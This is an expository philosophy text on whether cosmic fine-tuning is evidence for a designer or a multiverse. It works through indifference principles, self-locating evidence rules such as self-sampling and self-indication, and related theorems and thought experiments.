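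In 2012 Weisberg answered with an account of indifference on which that premise is false. We can illustrate the disagreement with one stringent set of laws and one lax set, each with a thousand possible settings of the constants. The stringent laws permit life at one setting and the lax laws at 999, so a thousand possible worlds contain life. Without a designer, all two thousand worlds are equally likely, so if we learn that there is life, the probability that the laws are stringent is 1/1,000.

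Now suppose that there is a designer who is sure to make life, and that we know nothing else about its preferences. Weisberg holds that we should treat all worlds with life as equally likely. The probability of stringent laws is then 1/1,000, the same as without a designer, so stringency is no evidence either way. A defender of White can say that we should instead treat the two sets of laws as equally likely, since the designer can adjust the constants to suit whichever it picks. The probability of stringent laws is then 1/2, and finding them favours a designer by 500 to 1.

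Dorst and Dorst motivate the second approach with the example of a novelist who is determined to have a hero overcome a challenge. Readers who know only this have no reason to expect the challenge to be easy, because the novelist can get the hero through a hard one.

Whether stringency adds evidence matters more than Weisberg's modest conclusion suggests. In the model, life alone favours a designer by only 2 to 1, because half of the undesigned worlds contain life. If stringency adds nothing, the total is also 2 to 1. With the real numbers in the first column of the table, Weisberg's kind of indifference would reduce the total from 10^120 to about 2.

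This also limits the force of a reply by Darren Bradley. In *Weisberg on design* (2012), he argues that a design argument survives because life supports design given that the universe is fine-tuned. This is true in the model, where life favours a designer by 1,000 to 1 under stringent laws and by hardly anything under lax laws. But if Weisberg is right about indifference, stringent laws themselves count against a designer by 500 to 1, so the laws and life together favour a designer by the same 2 to 1.

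### Being unsure which indifference is right

Dorst and Dorst think that both kinds of indifference have a good deal going for them, so we should be unsure which is correct. They then show that being unsure is enough to make stringency evidence for design. If you give White's approach a weight of just 1% in the model, and Weisberg's the other 99%, the probability of stringent laws given a designer is

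0.01 × 1/2 + 0.99 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.006,

which is about six times what it is without one.

With realistic numbers, the weight on White's approach can be far smaller. Hawthorne and Isaacs use an estimate that one in 10^53 random settings of the parameters would lead to life, which they consider very generous to the possibility of life. Stringency then supports design as long as the weight on White's approach exceeds 2 in 10^53. To give it less weight than that, you would have to prefer betting that a fair coin will land heads 175 times in a row to betting that White's approach is right.

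That threshold determines only which way the evidence points. The evidence grows stronger as the weight increases, and Dorst and Dorst tie the weight to old questions in metaphysics. If laws govern events and are more basic than those events, a designer might well choose the laws first and the constants afterwards, as White's approach requires. If laws are only patterns in what happens, there is less reason to expect that order. A deity who intervenes in the world also fits White's approach better than one who creates it and steps back. But with the chapter's figure of 10^-120, even a weight of one in a million would leave stringency favouring design by a factor of more than 10^113.

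Their treatment also shows that believers can't consistently count both lax laws and fine-tuned ones as further evidence for a designer, on top of life. Some suspect that believers would do this, praising the designer for a hospitable universe if physicists had found lax laws. In the model with a 1% weight, a designer would use lax laws 99.4% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, so lax laws favour a designer if we ignore the existence of life. Once we take life into account, the figure for chance rises to 99.9%, and lax laws count slightly against a designer.

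### Halvorson's reversal

Hans Halvorson goes further than Weisberg. In "Fine-Tuning Does Not Imply a Fine Tuner" (*Nautilus*, 2017), he argues that fine-tuning is evidence against God. According to Moon, the main idea of Halvorson's chapter in *Knowledge, Belief, and God* is similar. Moon says we should consider both how unlikely a universe is to be fine-tuned and how unlikely God would be to make one that needed fine-tuning. An omnipotent being who wanted life could have used laws under which life arose easily.

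Considered alone, stringent laws may well count against God. Hawthorne and Isaacs accept the general principle that life-unfriendly laws are evidence against God if and only if they are less likely given God than given no God. The strength of that evidence depends on how much less likely they are. If God would choose stringent laws with a probability of one in a million, and they are certain under atheism, then learning that the laws are stringent divides the odds of theism by a million, and the existence of life multiplies them by 10^120.

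To get from there to evidence against God, Halvorson needs his other argument, that the laws fix the chance of life whether or not God exists, so life could not offset the million. Without that argument, if God is sure to make life, the probability that God would choose stringent laws has to be below 10^-120 for there to be evidence against his existence.

The chapter's remark about "ordinary uncertainty", made in reply to Weisberg, also applies here. In the passage Climenhaga quotes, the uncertainty is about God's "being interested in quasars, physics, or the fine-tuning argument". A deity who cared about physics for its own sake might choose laws for their elegance and then find the constants that allow life.

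Someone who knew that God would never make life-unfriendly laws could ignore all this, since such laws would then prove that there is no God. In the companion paper, Hawthorne and Isaacs call claims of that kind "obviously tendentious" and note that sceptics don't generally make them. Weisberg's indifference is a subtler way to reach a probability near 10^-120, because it doesn't require knowing what God wants. But it treats a designer's choice among worlds with life as a blind draw. Dorst and Dorst point out that stringency is wholly irrelevant only if the distribution for that choice exactly matches the one for an undesigned universe. A small mismatch would make little difference to the odds, but a designer who gave any thought to the laws themselves would probably produce a very large one.

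## Is fine-tuning also evidence for many universes?

So far the package has excluded other universes. If there are enough of them and their constants vary at random, some will probably permit life, and we could only find ourselves in one of those. Such a collection is called a multiverse. Lewis and colleagues disagree about what explains fine-tuning. Geraint Lewis favours a multiverse, Luke Barnes favours God, and Philip Goff favours a God of limited power.

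Whether the multiverse or theism comes out as more probable can depend on whether the evidence is that life exists somewhere or that it exists in this universe. Suppose that an undesigned multiverse has a prior probability of one in a thousand and is so large that life somewhere is nearly certain. Its prior times its likelihood is then about 10^-3. For theism, with a prior and a likelihood of one in a million each, the product is 10^-12, so the multiverse is about 10^9 times as probable. But if only life in this universe counts, and its chance stays at 10^-120 however many other universes there are, the product for the multiverse falls to 10^-123 and theism is 10^111 times as probable.

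The comparison therefore turns on self-locating evidence, which is evidence about one's own place in the world, such as "my universe contains life".

### The "this universe" objection

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described a gambler who has to guess how many times the dice have been rolled that night. Before guessing, he asks to see the next roll, sees a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls. This is a mistake, because a double six on this roll has a probability of 1/36 however many rolls came before it. Hacking accused some multiverse theorists of the same error, and in 2000 Roger White extended the charge to every kind of multiverse.

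White supposes that a universe has n equally likely settings, of which one permits life, and calls our universe α. The chance that α permits life is 1/n whether or not other universes exist. Additional universes make it more likely that some universe permits life, but we know more specifically that α does. In White's analogy, a man who feels sick hears the suggestion that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that someone feels sick, but not that this man does.

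The gambler could have seen any roll, whereas we could not have seen a lifeless universe. *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, by Goff, describes a dispute about whether this difference matters. In P. J. McGrath's example, Jane sleeps while an unknown number of players roll dice, and someone will wake her only if at least one player rolls a double six. If she wakes, she has reason to think there are many players. White answered with a version in which every sleeper has her own partner and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six. Jane's waking is then no evidence about how many other sleepers there are. White thinks this version is closer to our situation, because if a different universe had permitted life, someone else would have lived in it.

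### Why a chance of 1/n may not be the right prior

In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) agree with White that we can't replace specific evidence with weaker evidence, but they dispute his step from the chance that α has life to the prior probability that it does.

In Hawthorne and Isaacs' model there is either one universe, labelled Universe One, or two, labelled Universe One and Universe Two. Nobody inside a universe can read its label. Roger lives in Universe One, which had a 1/n chance of life, and names his universe α. Because he doesn't know that α is Universe One, he can't assume that "α has life" has the same prior probability as "Universe One has life".

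A rigged name makes the point clearer. Let β be Universe One if that universe has life or is the only one, and otherwise Universe Two. Suppose each universe independently has a 0.1 chance of life. If there are two universes, β has life whenever either of them does. The probability that β has life is then 0.19, even if β turns out to be Universe One, whose own chance was 0.1.

α isn't rigged like this, and Isaacs and colleagues don't claim to know its correct prior. The table shows why it is hard to settle. It assumes 1,000 possible worlds, half with one universe and half with two, and the same 0.1 chance of life in each universe.

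| What we count | One-universe worlds | Two-universe worlds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where Universe One has life | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Worlds where some universe has life | 50 | 95 | 1.9 |
| Universes with life | 50 | 100 | 2 |

White's calculation amounts to using the top row. In the firing squad case we could count survivors, because each execution had one prisoner. Here the number of possible observers differs between the hypotheses, so we need a rule for what to count.

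### Three rules

White later dropped the name α and put the question in the first person, in terms of what *I* observe. Isaacs and colleagues do the same and compare three rules for this kind of evidence. Each rule multiplies the prior probability of a possible world by a weight, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

- **Compartmentalized Conditionalization** gives a world a weight of 1 if anyone in it has your evidence, and 0 otherwise.
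- **Self-Indication** uses the number of observers in the world who have your evidence.
- **Self-Sampling** uses the fraction of the world's observers who have your evidence, or 0 if the world has no observers.

Suppose three worlds are equally likely. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out World 2. Compartmentalized Conditionalization makes Worlds 1 and 3 equally likely. Self-Indication gives World 3 a probability of 2/3, because it has twice as many people in your position as World 1. Self-Sampling gives World 3 only 2/5, because a third of its people are not in your position.

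Now compare one universe with two. Let p be the chance of life in each universe, and assume at most one observer per universe. If your evidence is only "my universe has life", every possible observer shares it, so Self-Sampling and Compartmentalized Conditionalization agree. Both favour two universes by

(1 − (1 − p)²) / p = 2 − p.

Self-Indication compares the expected numbers of observers, which are 2p and p, so it favours two universes by 2 whatever p is.

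Let q be the probability that a given observer has the more detailed evidence. The table uses q = 0.01 for the detailed case.

| Factor in favour of two universes | Bare evidence, p = 0.1 | Bare evidence, p = 0.9 | Detailed evidence, p = 0.1 | Detailed evidence, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.999 | 1.991 |
| Self-Indication | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
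| Self-Sampling | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

These figures follow from the paper's general formulas for n universes against one, which are (1 − (1 − pq)^n)/(pq) for Compartmentalized Conditionalization, n for Self-Indication, and (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p for Self-Sampling. All three rules favour more universes, contrary to Hacking and White.

White anticipated something like Self-Indication and objected that it would make stringent laws weaken the case for a multiverse, because extra universes would add fewer observers. Isaacs and colleagues reply that stringent laws reduce the expected number of observers in a single universe by the same proportion, so the factor stays at n. But they accept his main complaint, that an argument isn't a fine-tuning argument if it works equally well without fine-tuning.

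They conclude that fine-tuning makes a difference under the other two rules. In practice, it matters much only under Self-Sampling, because under Compartmentalized Conditionalization the difference almost disappears once the evidence is realistic. If the evidence is so specific that even a multiverse probably contains nobody who has it, the factor is close to n whatever p is. Everyday experience is that specific. Isaacs and colleagues imagine reading one random-looking book from Jorge Luis Borges's library of all possible 410-page books. If a multiverse of 10^100 universes has a prior probability of one in a million, the evidence that someone reads that book raises the multiverse's probability to about 99.99...9%, with 94 nines in all.

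Neal (2006) reaches a similar result in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He starts by recommending conditioning on the fact that someone has all of your memories, and finds that this usually gives the same answers as combining Self-Sampling with Self-Indication.

Self-Sampling restores the original comparison between theism and the multiverse. In a large enough multiverse, the Self-Sampling factor approaches 1/p, or 10^120, which cancels the improbability of life and leaves the multiverse 10^9 times as probable as theism. Self-Indication favours the multiverse more with each universe added. With 10^123 universes, about a thousand would have life, and the odds would be about 10^12 to 1 in favour of the multiverse over a God who made only one universe.

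### The two theorems

Some other rule might still support White. Isaacs and colleagues prove two theorems that apply to any rule meeting these conditions:

- **Separable priors.** Each universe gets its features at random from the same distribution, independently of the others and of how many there are. The chance of life, p, is strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Locality.** Universes that are exact duplicates inside also contain observers with the same evidence.
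- **Evidential posteriors.** If the inhabited universes in two worlds match in their evidence, learning your evidence doesn't favour either world over the other. Extra empty universes make no difference.
- **Agents.** You are certain that there is at least one observer.

Theorem 1 is that the evidence then favours n universes over one, for any possible n greater than 1 and less than 1/p.

For example, suppose each universe has a probability p = 0.1 of being inhabited. The probability that exactly one universe is inhabited is 0.18 if there are two universes and 0.1 if there is one. Someone who knew that exactly one was inhabited couldn't tell whether there was also an empty one, so the evidence doesn't change this ratio of 1.8. If there are two universes, both might also be inhabited, which can only raise the ratio, so the evidence favours two universes over one by a factor of at least 1.8.

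The same reasoning gives a factor of at least n(1 − p)^(n−1), which is roughly 0.37 × 10^120 with the chapter's figure for p and about 10^120 universes. If we treat a universe made by God in the same way, this factor alone makes such a multiverse about 4 × 10^8 times as probable as theism on the illustrative numbers.

Theorem 2 covers every possible n above 1 but needs another condition, which the paper calls ordinariness: if every universe were inhabited, your evidence wouldn't favour one universe over n. The factor is then at least (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p, which is its value under Self-Sampling with bare evidence. Isaacs and colleagues don't regard ordinariness as a general requirement of reason. Self-Sampling can violate it, for instance if our universe seems to have surprisingly few inhabitants.

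Defenders of White have to reject one of the conditions, most obviously the condition that empty universes make no difference. When exactly one of two universes has life, the one with life is Universe Two half the time, and White's count leaves those cases out. On his view, an empty universe elsewhere makes it less likely that you are the inhabitant of the one with life. That is hard to accept unless something guaranteed that your universe would be Universe One.

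Separability is also open to doubt, and theism is one of the paper's examples. Suppose God insists on life in at least one universe but doesn't care how many there are. Life is certain whether there is one universe or many, so under Self-Sampling the bare evidence favours neither. Fine-tuning therefore gives someone who already believes in such a God no reason to believe in a multiverse as well.

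### Can we take this universe for granted?

Bostrom (2002), in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, finds an odd asymmetry in White's position. Suppose one universe and two are equally likely, and each universe has probability p = 0.1 of having life. If we learn that some universe has life, the probability of two rises to about 66%. If we then learn that the universe with life is α, White's position implies that the probability falls back to 50%. Bostrom sees no reason why life in this universe, rather than in another, should count against a multiverse.

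White has an answer if α exists on both hypotheses, because life anywhere else would then prove there is more than one universe. Boyce uses this idea to defend White in *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*. Following Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust, he treats "this universe exists" as background and asks what fine-tuning adds to it.

In Boyce's model, a separate coin toss decides whether each of two rooms exists. Each room that exists has a sleeper, who wakes only if a pair of dice comes up double six. Before Jane has any evidence, the probability that both rooms exist is 1/4. Given that this room exists, the probability is 1/2, because the other room depends on a separate coin. Learning that she is awake in this room leaves it at 1/2. Boyce concludes that there may be a good argument for a multiverse from the existence of our universe, but not from its fine-tuning.

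His own figures support this only under Self-Indication, which gives two rooms a final probability of 1/2 whether or not waking depends on the dice. Under Self-Sampling, that probability is 71/143, just under 1/2, if waking requires a double six, and 1/3 if waking is guaranteed. The dice therefore almost double the odds of two rooms. Boyce says they merely weaken some evidence against two rooms, namely that Jane is one particular observer out of a possible two. But the order in which we consider the evidence doesn't change its total effect, which under Self-Sampling depends on how likely she was to wake.

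Boyce's conclusion doesn't help theism either. If the existence of this universe supports a multiverse, we should count that support when we calculate the odds, even if we don't call it fine-tuning.

### Goff's cases

Goff's version of the objection answers the worry that Jane exists before anyone rolls the dice. In his story, Jane learns that the doctor who carried out her mother's IVF was having a breakdown and decided to fertilise the egg only if two dice both came up six. She would be wrong to conclude from the double six that many other doctors also rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise an egg.

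That seems right, but the world in this story is full of people whatever the dice show. If people could come into existence only through these rolls, a world with one doctor would be empty 35 times out of 36. With a hundred doctors, someone would exist about 94% of the time. Self-Sampling would then favour a hundred doctors by about 34 to 1, and Self-Indication by 100 to 1. Goff can still insist that Jane's own egg had a 1/36 chance, but the original story no longer settles whether she has evidence for many doctors.

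A case in his paper with Lewis and Barnes has the same problem. A sniper will shoot Sara as she enters a casino unless the first player she would see is winning big. Her survival doesn't show that the casino is full, but she was going to walk into that room anyway.

Goff also denies that our existence could support a multiverse. He argues that infinitely many universes might have existed, so the probability that ours is among any finite number of actual universes is 1/∞, whether that number is one or a trillion. But if there were m equally likely candidates, n universes would be n times as likely as one to include ours. As with the expert and the amateur at darts, that ratio stays the same however small both probabilities become.

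Some defenders of the multiverse reply to White that our universe could not have had different constants, so more universes make ours more likely to exist. Goff's most original point is that people who believe in eternal inflation, the theory that space keeps expanding rapidly while "bubble universes" form within it, can't use this reply. In the version that also uses string theory, random processes set the constants of a region of space that already exists, so that same region could have turned out lifeless.

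This is persuasive against that reply, but the theorems don't rely on it. Eternal inflation raises the separate question of whether the constants vary between bubbles. If they don't, there is a probability p that life exists in every bubble, and otherwise it exists in none. If they do, life almost certainly exists somewhere, given enough bubbles. Self-Sampling therefore favours variation by a factor of nearly 1/p. Self-Indication favours neither hypothesis, because the expected number of inhabited bubbles is the same on both. So Goff's doubt that fine-tuning supports varying constants is correct under Self-Indication but not under Self-Sampling.

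### What each rule costs

Self-Sampling leads to the Doomsday argument. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life on Earth in 2200. If the device fails, humanity will last a billion years and spread beyond the galaxy. You know who you are and when you live, so exactly one observer has your evidence either way. But that observer is a much larger fraction of all observers if humanity ends in 2200. If survival would mean ten billion times as many people in total, Self-Sampling raises the odds of doom from one in a million to 10,000 to 1 in favour. The arithmetic is the same as for the jar of numbered balls, where a low number favoured the smaller jar.

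To apply Self-Sampling, we also have to decide who counts as an observer. Including ants or supercomputers can change the conclusions we reach, and Neal thinks it absurd that our beliefs about human extinction should depend on such a choice.

Self-Indication cancels the Doomsday argument because it favors longer histories, which contain more observers. But it faces the Presumptuous Philosopher objection, which Neal also describes. In this thought experiment, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but the first predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the second only ten. A philosopher who accepts Self-Indication will think the first theory a trillion times as probable as the second, and will keep believing it after almost any experiment against it, because the chance that the experiment is faulty is far greater than one in a trillion.

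Compartmentalized Conditionalization gives the wrong answer in a much simpler case. Three people each see a red or a green light, and a fair coin decides whether one or two of the lights are red. If you see red, you should think two red lights twice as likely as one, as both other rules imply. But someone sees red either way, so Compartmentalized Conditionalization leaves the odds even. It can also change your probabilities for no good reason. If you are equally likely to be alone or one of two people, and everyone then tosses a coin, the probability that you are alone falls from 1/2 to 2/5 whichever way your coin lands.

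All three rules divide a world's probability equally among the observers in it who have your evidence. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), a draft that Hawthorne co-wrote, discusses a problem that Boltzmann brains pose for this equal division. Boltzmann brains are brains that form by random fluctuation and have false memories. If most observers with your evidence were Boltzmann brains, equal division would imply that you are probably one. Favouring ordinary observers avoids this, but Dogramaci and colleagues find that it creates puzzles about when to defer to known chances. The two multiverse theorems don't assume equal division, so they also apply to a rule that favours ordinary observers, provided it meets their conditions.
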